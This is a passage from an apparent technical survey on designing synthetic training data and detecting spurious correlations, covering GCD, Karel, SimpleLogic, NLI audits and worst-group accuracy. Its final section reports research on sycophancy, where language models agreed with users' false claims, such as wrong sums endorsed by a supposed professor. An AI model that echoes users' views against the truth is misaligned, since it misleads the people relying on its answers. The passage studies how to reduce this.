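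Hard cases may also be rare. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) includes a task with pairs of four-digit numbers, which is harder when the two numbers share leading digits. If pairs are drawn uniformly, only one in nine has the same first digit, and one in 900 has the same first three. The researchers instead drew equally from five groups, in which zero, one, two, three or four leading digits were forced to match.

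In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small networks to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million, and compared several training distributions. When the numbers are drawn uniformly, the GCDs are unevenly distributed, with about 61% of pairs having a GCD of 1, 0.6% a GCD of 10 and 0.006% a GCD of 100. He also tried *log-uniform* numbers, which include about as many one-digit as six-digit numbers, and a log-uniform distribution of answers, in which a GCD of 10 is a tenth as common as a GCD of 1.

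The table shows how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 the networks learned. The results depended on the number base in which Charton wrote the problems.

| Training distribution | Correct GCDs, base 10 | Correct GCDs, best base |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 38 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers and answers | 65 | 91 |

A model can score well without having learned much. A network trained on uniformly sampled numbers in base 30 gave the correct greatest common divisor (GCD) for 94.7% of random pairs, but it could correctly predict only 27 different GCDs.

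Charton also tried making all the answers equally common, which made the predictions unstable. One base-10 network went from 81% accuracy on random pairs to 6% after one more round of training. It couldn't tell pairs with a GCD of 1 from those with a GCD of 3 or 7, so it gave them all the same answer. That answer changed from round to round because no guess was better than the others, whereas 1 is the best guess when a GCD of 1 is the most common. After long training in base 1000, one network learned 95 GCDs this way, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, the most common kind in ordinary use.

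### Teaching a model to write robot programs

Shin and colleagues tested the value of coverage on Karel, an educational programming language for steering a robot around a grid of walls and markers. Their model is given five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after a program runs, and has to write a program that produces the same changes. The program counts as correct if it also works on a sixth pair that the model wasn't given.

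They first trained an existing model on its original synthetic dataset, and it solved 73.52% of the original test set. They then kept the test programs but replaced the grids with ones uniformly distributed in size, in the share of cells with walls, in the share with markers, and in the number of markers per marked cell. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. The paper gives the drop as 44.6 percentage points, but the two accuracies are 45.6 points apart.

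Shin and colleagues drew these properties directly, so the Karel experiment doesn't test the acceptance formula. However, they discarded sets of grids on which a program crashed or left a branch unused, which can bring back some correlation between grids and programs. For example, a program that picks up markers crashes on an empty cell, so the grids that remain for it may have more markers than average.

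*Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* next trained a new model on the original training programs, with grids drawn in the uniform way, and compared it with the original model on 12 narrow test sets, each with fixed shares of walls and markers. The table gives the original model's accuracy first and the retrained model's second.

| Cells with walls / markers | Mostly few markers per marked cell | One to nine, equally likely | Mostly many |
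|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 85% | 24.30% → 69.37% | 1.32% → 70.21% | 0.04% → 68.99% |
| 25% / 65% | 21.08% → 63.25% | 2.98% → 63.74% | 0.08% → 62.78% |
| 65% / 25% | 16.63% → 65.83% | 13.31% → 67.39% | 6.63% → 68.09% |
| 85% / 5% | 15.99% → 77.32% | 12.88% → 78.63% | 12.98% → 80.19% |

The retrained model did far better on every set and about as well as specialised models. Those models, each trained on a single narrow type of grid, scored 60% to 70% on that type but usually very low on the others.

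The improvement may be smaller than the first study reported. When Suh and Timen rebuilt the 12 test sets from the published description, the original model averaged 29.61%, compared with 10.68% in the first study. The model trained on uniform grids averaged 62.46%, so the gain was about 33 points instead of 59. They suspect that training had gone badly for the original model in the first study. They also found that the model trained on uniform grids did worse on the original test set, scoring 60.68% compared with 73.44% for the original model.

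Shin and colleagues also tried 36 problems that people had written for programming courses.

| Examples shown in training | Original grids | Uniform grids |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 4 of 36 solved | 7 of 36 solved |
| Between one and five | 12 of 36 solved | 11 of 36 solved |

Varying the number of examples helped both models, and the advantage of uniform grids disappeared. The human-written problems always had fewer than five examples, often only one, and their grids resembled those in the original dataset. There were so few problems that a difference of one or even three solved could easily be chance. Still, the experiment suggests that the designer should prioritize uniform distributions for the variables that will change when people use the model.

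### Gaps in the programs

The original Karel programs had gaps in coverage too. Few had one loop inside another, and the original model solved only 0.64% of a test set of such programs. It also did badly on new programs that were very simple, containing only actions such as moving and turning. It solved 16% of those with one action and 73.06% of those with eight, compared with 99.24% of the action-only programs in the original test set. Shin and colleagues then found that every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one move.

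Adding 20,000 action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.06% to 78.12% for programs with eight actions, but only from 16% to 20% for programs with one. Only five one-action programs are possible, so the model must have seen each of them thousands of times, and it is unclear why it still failed. Accuracy on the original test set fell slightly, to 71.8%.

In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, Shin and colleagues also split the programs by whether they had an odd or even number of *tokens* (the words and symbols that make up a program), a factor few designers would think to list. A model trained on odd-length programs solved 59.26% of the odd-length test programs and 41.69% of the even-length ones.

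### Filtering calculator problems

Shin and colleagues tested the acceptance formula on simple arithmetic. A network read an expression such as 5+4*(2+3) and had to give the last digit of the result, here 5. Two generators built expressions in different ways. One repeatedly chose between a digit and an operation, and the other first chose how deeply to nest the operations. The test set mixed expressions from these generators and two others.

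| Variable made more uniform (ε = 0.025) | Digit-or-operation generator | Depth-first generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.25% | 83.83% |
| Length | +3.84 points | +4.35 points |
| Maximum depth of parentheses | +5.92 | +4.24 |
| Average depth of parentheses | +4.02 | +2.14 |
| Number of operations | +6.72 | +1.19 |
| Number of parentheses | +4.51 | +2.32 |

Every filter helped, by an average of 5.00 points for the first generator and 2.84 for the second, even though the filters reduced the variables' distance from a uniform distribution, measured by KL divergence, by only 14% to 47%. The best variable differed between the generators, and the designer has to come up with the candidate variables. Shin and colleagues consider this a core limitation of the method.

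### Searching for data on which the model fails

Instead of choosing variables to make uniform, Suh and Timen search for distributions on which the current model does badly. They used DeepCoder, a language for programs that manipulate lists of whole numbers. Four settings defined each distribution: the smallest and largest number and the shortest and longest list. The method works in rounds:

1. Pick several distributions at random and generate 100 problems from each.
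2. Keep the distributions on which the model fails most often.
3. Make slightly altered copies of these and test them in the same way, several times over.
4. Add problems from the worst distribution found to the training set, train the model again and start the next round.

Suh and Timen began with 140,000 ordinary problems and added 160,000 over 20 rounds. They compared the result with three other training sets of the same size. One used Shin's filter, and another followed *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian and colleagues, 2019), which favoured small numbers because more programs accept them. Clymo and colleagues also used a constraint solver to find inputs that bring out different behaviours of a program, but Suh and Timen left that method out because its description lacked some details and its reported advantage was only 2.4%.

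The table shows accuracy on programs of five lines. The last column uses a separate search for the hardest distribution for each model.

| Training data | Clymo-style problems | Numbers from 1 to 10 | Hardest distribution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% | 60.4% | 6% |
| Shin's filter | 21.8% | 62.0% | 9% |
| Clymo-style | 97.4% | 44.0% | 51% |
| Adversarial search | 89.0% | 70.0% | 81% |

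Shin's filter helped little here, partly because it changed the data only slightly. Many DeepCoder programs accept only certain inputs, and the filter reduced the distance from a uniform distribution by just 10.7%. In Karel, where uniform grids are easy to make, the adversarial search averaged 62.53% on the 12 narrow test sets, almost the same as the 62.46% for uniform grids.

The last column favours the adversarial method, since the same kind of search produced its training data. The search also misses hard cases outside the distributions it can describe. It found no distribution on which the adversarially trained model scored below 81%, but that model scored 70% on numbers from 1 to 10. The designer still has to choose the range of distributions, though Suh and Timen argue that this is easier than choosing the right variables to make uniform.

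If a bird classifier relied on the background, an adversarial search would add waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Starting from the 2,000 photographs, adding 900 of each would balance the groups, but adding more would make land a sign of a waterbird. Because an adversarial search isn't designed to make a nuisance factor independent of the label, the designer should check the group counts after each round.

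*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains the generator itself, a language model, by rewarding it based on how a second model learns from its text. The trained generator produced better text than the unchanged one. But training on any of the synthetic text, including the best, made the second model worse at predicting natural text.

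## Testing for correlations the generator created by accident

A designer can count how often each listed factor occurs with each label and adjust the sampler until the counts are even. But an example also has properties that nobody set, which result from how the generator builds it. In logic problems, for example, the number of rules predicts the answer even when a program writes the problems at random, and a language model trained on them can learn to use that number instead of reasoning.

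### Logic problems about Alice

Zhang, Li and colleagues found this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is kind") and some rules ("If kind and proud, then calm"), and asks whether another adjective applies to Alice. The label is True if the facts and rules prove that it does, and False if they don't. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. A problem uses 5 to 30 of them, with up to four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. Its *depth*, from 0 to 6, is the number of steps in the shortest proof or, when the answer is False, how far the rules must be followed to be sure there is no proof.

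A simple procedure called *forward chaining* solves every such problem. It marks the facts as proved, then marks the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all proved, and repeats that step until nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT, a small language model by current standards, can represent this procedure. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer turns the text into a list of rules and each later layer carries out one round of marking.

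In each round, the hand-built model checks whether any rule has proved a condition, which gives a value of at least 0.8 if so and at most 0.2 if not. It then adds the values of a rule's three conditions, counting missing conditions as true, and accepts the conclusion if the total reaches 2.4. Three proved conditions always reach 2.4, while two proved and one unproved give at most 2.2. The model solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, lack of capacity isn't the reason.

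Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would give poor coverage. There are so many more ways to write a long problem than a short one that over 99.99% of the draws would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers:

- The *rule-priority* sampler draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random and works out the label by forward chaining.
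- The *label-priority* sampler decides which adjectives are true and which are false, then draws facts and rules that agree with this.

Either sampler can produce any problem in the family. Zhang and colleagues used each one to make 560,000 problems, 80,000 at each depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
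| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same for both samplers, so a model that had learned them would have done well on both. Training on a mixture of the two sets seemed to solve the problem, with 95.6% accuracy at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the label-priority sampler so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

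### Why more rules mean more True answers

Adding a rule to a problem never makes a proved conclusion unprovable, because rules only add conclusions. Suppose a program writes a problem with 20 random rules and then adds another. If the answer was True, it stays True. If it was False, the new rule may complete a proof. Therefore

P(True | 21 rules) ≥ P(True | 20 rules)

as long as the program draws the facts, the question and each rule in the same way at every length. In the rule-priority set, the share of True answers is 49.9% among problems with 38 rules and 92.7% among those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call such a summary a *statistical feature*, meaning that it predicts the label without solving the problem.

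Here the correlation follows from the task, whereas the editor who kept only ducks on ponds could have chosen differently. Zhang and colleagues also found it in the label-priority set and under uniform sampling, though its strength varied with the sampler. A model that has learned the correlation's strength in one set will therefore make mistakes in another.

More facts also make a True answer more likely, while more conditions per rule make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. A model can combine these statistics, and some combinations may be too complicated for a designer to think of.

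Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules by making a new rule-priority set in which, for each number of rules up to 80, half of the answers were True. This range covers 90% of the problems. The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Original rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
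| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues argue that only its use of the number of rules can explain this. But the second model lost 2.6 points on the same test, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder in other ways. The gain of almost 11 points on label-priority problems is better evidence that the correlation did harm. Even so, 68.1% is far below 97.0%, so removing this one feature solved only part of the problem.

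### The cost of balancing by discarding

Zhang and colleagues balanced the set by generating extra problems and throwing some away. The cost is easy to work out. Suppose a set has N problems with a certain number of rules, and a share p of them are True. A balanced set of the same size needs N/2 of each label. If the designer generates k times as many problems, the rarer label supplies k × N × min(p, 1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to N/2 gives

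k = 0.5 ÷ min(p, 1 − p)

With 80 rules, p = 0.927 and k is about 6.8. Balancing several features together costs more, because together they predict the label better. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they fix one value after another:

| Problems with | Share True | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule | 0.975 | 20.0 |
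| The same, with 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The average counts a rule's conclusion as well as its conditions, and counts each fact as a rule with one adjective. These figures are minimums for the whole dataset, since other combinations may be more uneven. If each further feature tripled the figure, five more would raise it from 55.6 to about 13,500.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible. This is too pessimistic for a single feature. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 took them 20 hours on a 40-core machine, and they estimated 200 hours for up to 110. They could have reduced this time by generating extra problems only for the rule counts that needed them, since the rule-priority sampler sets the number of rules itself. However, the computation needed would still grow rapidly with the number of features.

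### Matched problems with opposite answers

The computation needed grows because problems are generated at random and some are discarded. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim about statistical patterns to datasets that nobody has "adversarially constructed". Instead of generating problems at random, a designer could construct each one together with counterparts that have the opposite answer.

Here are eight small problems built this way. Each has two rules, one fact and one question.

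| Rules | Fact | Is Alice calm? | Is Alice brave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If kind, then calm. If proud, then brave. | Alice is kind | True | False |
| If kind, then calm. If proud, then brave. | Alice is proud | False | True |
| If proud, then calm. If kind, then brave. | Alice is kind | False | True |
| If proud, then calm. If kind, then brave. | Alice is proud | True | False |

Every problem has the same number of facts, rules and conditions, so these counts don't help predict the answer. Among problems that share any two of the three parts (the rules, the fact and the question), the answer is True for half, so a model has to use all three parts to predict it.

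The designer discards nothing, so k = 1 no matter how many statistics the eight problems share. The designer can make the problems harder by replacing each rule with a chain of six rules and adding the same irrelevant rules to all eight. The inefficiency of filtering therefore doesn't prove that a generator can't balance many features at once.

But matched sets can have their own regularities. A model can solve these eight problems by starting from the fact and following matching words to the answer, without learning that a rule with two conditions requires both. It might then wrongly conclude "calm" from "If kind and proud, then calm" when Alice is only kind. The designer would also need matched sets for rules with several conditions and for conclusions with more than one proof. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on such sets, so it is unknown whether a model trained on them would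 do better on problems from a new sampler.

Some later generators do part of this. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one that generates a logical formula, then draws truth values for its variables until it has one set that makes the formula true and three that make it false. A model has to pick the set that makes the formula true. All four options share the same formula, so a model can't use the formula's length to tell which is correct. However, if a formula consists mostly of "and" and "or", the option with the most true variables may be a good guess, for the same reason that extra facts help in SimpleLogic.

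Removing one shortcut can also create another. The generator in *A Implies B* (2024) produces problems with two separate chains of reasoning and a question about one of them. When the question is about the simpler chain, the generator always makes that chain's premise true, so that a model can't skip the relevant rule. But a true premise makes the conclusion true, so every question about that chain would have the same answer. This matters less in a study of how existing models work than it would in a training set.

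### Results for larger models

BERT is far smaller than current language models. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on SimpleLogic-type problems with depths up to 11. One test set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random characters. They trained only the last two models in the table on the task, using 40,000 problems with depths up to 7.

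| Model | Ordinary adjectives | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the task | 73% | 53% |
| BERT-base, trained on the task | 71% | 61% |

GPT-5's perfect score is hard to explain by statistical features, because they rarely determine the answer completely. Claude Opus 4.1's result suggests that the model depended on familiar words, although strings of random characters may also be hard to read. Roy and colleagues changed the depth and the vocabulary but didn't write a second sampler, so they didn't repeat Zhang's test. Their results also don't show whether a large model *trained* on rule-priority problems would learn to count rules.

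*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes closer, because it examines models after training. Accuracy on problems with 16 to 19 steps, which were absent from the training data, was about 10% lower than on problems with 12 to 15. The trained models also did well on other logic datasets, and the paper presents this as evidence of genuine reasoning. The results on other datasets are stronger evidence than those on longer problems, since longer problems from the same generator may contain the same clues.

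*Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) reports less favourable results. It tested whether models could solve every version of a problem when only the wording changed. At depths of 7 and 8, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 did this for close to 0% of problems. The measure is demanding, because a model that got 80% of versions right, with independent errors, would solve all ten versions of a problem only 11% of the time.

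Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the words stating the facts kept influencing the computation in the middle layers, and in the late layers when the problem was hard. A model that only counted rules would not need to look up the facts. But they studied problems of one or two steps, whereas BERT's failures on the label-priority set became severe only at greater depths.

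### Predict the label from single statistics

A designer can audit a synthetic dataset with five tests, the first two of which need no finished model. The easiest is to compute simple statistics for every example, such as its length or its number of rules, and check how well each one predicts the label. For individual words, the designer can use the z-test that Gardner and colleagues applied to SNLI. A small decision tree can check whether combinations of statistics predict the label. The designer should fit the tree on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on another, because some statistics will predict the label by chance.

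For text data, a language model can help suggest patterns to test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a model a sample of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. For MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates. A program then tested each pattern for a correlation with a label, repeated the test on separate examples, and selected ten.

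One of the ten is a negation such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence. It occurs in 31.6% of the contradictions, and 53% of the pairs that have it are contradictions. With three equally common labels, it must then occur in about 14% of the other pairs. The usual measure of such a link is the *odds ratio*:

(0.316 ÷ 0.684) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 2.8

Ravuru and Srivastava report 2.86. They also found that in MultiNLI, a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first was associated with the neutral label, and shared words were associated with entailment. MultiNLI is a collected dataset, but the same search would work on generated text.

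Patterns can reveal correlations that single words don't. In CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, the ten words most strongly linked to a label were all insults. But the patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that people had annotated, even though the program had no access to those annotations.

The test can only check statistics that a person or model has proposed. UNMASK can't express topic or style as a line of code. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to part of a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. They note that there may have been no surface signal, or that the patterns couldn't express it.

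### Train on examples with the core feature removed

To look for clues that nobody has proposed, the designer can hide the core feature and train a model on what remains. In the bird pictures, this means covering the bird. With sentence pairs, the designer can remove the first sentence, since no one can tell from the second alone whether it contradicts the first. If the model still predicts the label better than chance on new examples, the remaining part contains information about the label.

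In SimpleLogic, the designer could train a model on the rules alone, without the facts or the question. The model would do better than chance because the number of rules predicts the answer. It could also find features of the rules that are not on any list. The same model would score 50% on the eight matched problems.

The designer has to decide how far above chance a score must be to justify investigating. On 1,000 test examples with two equally common labels, a model that guesses at random will usually score within about three points of 50%, so a score of 55% would be high enough.

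Removing the core feature properly can be difficult. A duck-shaped grey patch still shows a duck, so the designer should use a rectangle of the same size and position in every picture. The test also misses clues that matter only in combination with the core feature, such as the total brightness of the bird and its background. A score at chance may only mean that the model was too small or had too few examples to find the clue.

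A high score doesn't prove that a model trained on complete examples uses the clue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five target sounds with unrelated ones in the training data. Removing the extra sound clearly hurt the classifiers for four pairs, including birds with wind and cars with male speech, but the fifth pair, dogs with a clock, showed no sign of a shortcut. The remaining tests therefore examine a trained model.

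### Test on a second, independently written sampler

This test follows Zhang's experiment. Someone writes a second sampler for the same task, ideally without reading the first one's code, and measures how much accuracy falls on its examples. The second sampler should build examples in a different order, as the label-priority sampler does by choosing the answers first. Accuracy also dropped on new Karel grids, where a second distribution again revealed a failure that the original test set had missed.

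Accuracy may also fall because the new problems are harder. To check, the designer can train a second model on them. In Zhang's experiment, the second model scored 99.0% at depth 6, so BERT could learn to solve the label-priority problems that the first model got wrong.

Designers should break results down by difficulty. The rule-priority model averaged about 88% on label-priority problems across all seven depths, but it did little better than guessing on the deepest ones. A designer who looked only at the average might accept the model.

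Testing on data from a second sampler can't reveal a clue that works equally well in both sets. The number of rules correlates with the label in the same direction in every set Zhang and colleagues examined, so the test exposes reliance on it only to the extent that the strength of the correlation differs. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because the model trained on data from both samplers still failed on data from a third. When a model does fail, the test doesn't identify the clue it relied on.

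### Change one factor in counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* is two examples that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. If the property shouldn't affect the label, the model's answer should stay the same. A rendering engine can show the same duck in the same pose on a pond and in a car park. In SimpleLogic, a designer can take an unprovable problem and add rules about unrelated adjectives. The correct answer is still False, so if the model assigns a higher probability to True, that would show it uses the number of rules.

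*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also varies several factors separately. Across sixteen open-weight models, accuracy on simple chains of "if" statements stayed largely stable as the chains grew longer, and irrelevant statements reduced it only gradually. The models did worst at detecting contradictions between premises. Models trained to follow instructions tended to follow the chain anyway, while those trained to reason detected contradictions more often but still unreliably.

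With natural text, the second example has to be written, so Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to remove a pattern from a sentence pair while preserving the relation between the sentences. They ran the pattern's line of code to check that the pattern was gone, and used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the meaning. They then measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern changed.

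| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
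| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training. Removing the pattern in the last row changed the probability about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. That pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples to establish the effect. Ravuru and Srivastava instead take it as proof that a model may ignore even a very strong correlation.

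The edits also don't always preserve the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 did. If the other six each lowered the model's probability from 1 to 0, they would account for an average change of 6 points, nearly as much as the smaller effects in the table. Their true contribution is probably much lower. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried the method on sentiment classifiers, removing specific words such as "excellent" while preserving the verdict changed the probability by less than one point on average, and no pattern passed.

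Sometimes one edit removes several patterns at once, which makes each look more important than it is. An image generator would cause the same problem if it changed the duck along with the background.

Pairs can also miss a shortcut when another shortcut compensates for it. In the city car example, changing only the background lowered the score from 4.5 to 0.5, which is still above zero, so the model's answer stayed correct. The designer should therefore record the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and change factors both one at a time and together.

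### Report worst-group accuracy

The groups for this last test can come from the designer's list of factors or from anything the earlier tests found. For SimpleLogic, the designer might compare the model's performance on problems with few rules and problems with many, separately for True and False answers. A model that relied on the number of rules would do worst on True problems with few rules and False problems with many.

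On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy in 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% in its worst group. Retraining the last layer on groups balanced using the patterns from their search raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, with average accuracy at 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% in the worst group. Using single-word patterns selected with the same statistical tests gave 68.2%.

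Accuracy is worth publishing for every group, because raising it for some can lower it for others. With a different training method, using the patterns from *UNMASK* instead of single words made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones for each of the eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava think this method weakened the link between identity and toxicity so much that the model missed some real abuse.

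Small groups make the measure unreliable. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 16 groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will typically be about 85% just by chance. With a generator, the designer can make 1,000 or more test examples per group, which reduces the problem considerably. But more examples don't help with a factor that nobody used to define the groups, such as the birds' spread wings.

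### Watching a model during training

The tests above examine a dataset or a finished model, but some researchers look for signs of a shortcut while the model is still learning. They often start from the observation that models learn easy clues early. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured digits quickly learned to use the colour, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a case in which the spurious feature eventually suppresses the useful one. An early preference for a shortcut is therefore not enough to predict whether the finished model will rely on it.

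Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict such failures. He trained small networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and added a coloured pixel that always matched the label. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while before a lasting gap opened. He used a simple predictor to forecast whether a gap of more than five points would open within the next 200 training steps. The predictor had no access to the pictures without the pixel, and its inputs were nine quantities from ordinary training, such as the loss, the size of the weight changes and the network's confidence, summarised over the last 100 steps.

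| Inputs to the predictor | Accuracy, same kind of network | Accuracy, another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps so far | 50% | 50% |
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Confidence and uncertainty only | 66% | 65% |

Guessing would give 50%. In runs where no gap opened, the predictor with all nine quantities gave a false warning at about 3% of the steps. When it had only their current values, without recent history, it gave false warnings at 75% to 82% of the steps. Even a 3% rate could mean hundreds of false warnings in a run of 12,000 steps.

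The predictor also had to learn from earlier runs in which Monin knew what the shortcut was. It is not yet known whether it would work for an unknown or imperfect shortcut, or in a large model. For now, if a generator can make examples without the suspected clue, a designer would do better to test on those directly.

Training records can also help identify individual examples worth inspecting. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared text written by people with text written by language models. For each example, they recorded the average probability a classifier gave to the right label during training, how much this varied, and how often the classifier was right. Most of the synthetic sets for sentiment and emotion were easier to learn than the human ones. The difficulty of the synthetic sentiment examples also tended to depend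 on the classifier's architecture, which Lago and colleagues think may be a sign of biases that only some models pick up.

Lago and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the third of each set that had received the highest probabilities, and tested them on reviews written by people, with five possible ratings. With human-written training data, accuracy fell from 58.1% for the full set to 56.5% for the selected third. With data written by Gemma 12B, it fell from 38.3% to 19.9%, about the level of guessing. The easiest synthetic examples may contain clues that don't exist in real reviews, but accuracy could also have fallen because the selected third had too few examples of some ratings. The researchers didn't determine why the examples were easy to learn, so a designer would still have to test the easiest ones for specific clues.

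## Breaking correlations in text used to train language models

Removing a spurious correlation from text is harder than changing the background of an image, because the words that determine the label sit in the same sentence as words that merely tend to accompany it. A designer can generate new text from a template, with a program controlling what fills each slot, or edit existing text, altering only the words needed to change its label.

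### The user's opinion as a nuisance factor

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a template to generate training data that reduces it. The label is whether a claim is true, and the nuisance factor is whether the user says they agree with it.

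Wei and colleagues studied Google's PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training to follow instructions. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, larger models repeated the user's view more often, and so did models trained to follow instructions. They suggest that the models may not have learned from the instruction data to distinguish opinions from instructions.

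The models also followed the user's opinion on questions with an obvious answer. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model almost always disagreed with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too.

In the training template, an invented professor of linguistics introduces themselves, gives an opinion on a claim and asks whether the model agrees with the claim.

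| Slot | How the program fills it |
|---|---|
| Claim | Takes a text and its label from one of 17 public datasets, then states that the text "is" or "is not" an example of that label |
| Opinion | Picks "agree" or "disagree" at random |
| Name, age, universities | Picks them at random from fixed lists or ranges |
| Order of the two answers | Picks it at random |
| Correct answer | "Agree" if the claim is true, "Disagree" if it is false |

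The 17 datasets contain about 1.7 million labelled texts for tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and sorting news by topic. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, the program can generate the true statement that the text's sentiment is positive or the false statement that it is not.

The program chooses the truth of the claim and the user's opinion separately, so 1,000 prompts would contain about 250 of each combination. The user agrees with about 500 claims, of which 250 are true:

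P(claim is true | user agrees) = 250/500 = 0.5 = P(claim is true)

A model that always sided with the user would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

Wei and colleagues then removed claims that the model couldn't classify correctly. They reasoned that if a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the correct answers will look random to it, and it can't learn that the truth is independent of the opinion. They deleted the user's introduction and opinion from 100,000 prompts and tested each model on the remaining question. If the model answered wrongly, they dropped the original prompt from its training set. Because the model answered without seeing the opinion, this filter can't bring back a link between opinion and truth.

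They trained each model for 1,000 steps on five parts of this data to one part of ordinary instruction data. After training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on the questions without a correct answer. The new data contained no arithmetic, but the larger models still rejected the false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. Without the filter, one of the models with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the sums. Average scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%.

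Every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when no user gave an opinion. The improvement on questions of opinion was larger where the test resembled the training template. Training for more than 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again.

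### A clue in the template

After training, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, always agreed with the false sums. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to know which claims were true. It had scored close to chance on the bare questions, so most of the prompts that passed its filter were ones it had answered correctly by luck.

The template suggests a more specific explanation. True claims say that a text "is" its label, and false claims say that it "is not". In the ten datasets whose labels don't contain "not", a model can therefore answer without judging the text, by disagreeing if "not" comes before the label and agreeing otherwise. The false sums contain no "not", so a model that had learned this rule would agree with all of them, as the smallest model did. The larger models rejected the sums, so they must have learned something else.

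This explanation is untested, but the clue is easy to remove. The program could also use wrong labels:

| Claim about "this movie is great" | True or false |
|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment | True |
| It is not positive sentiment | False |
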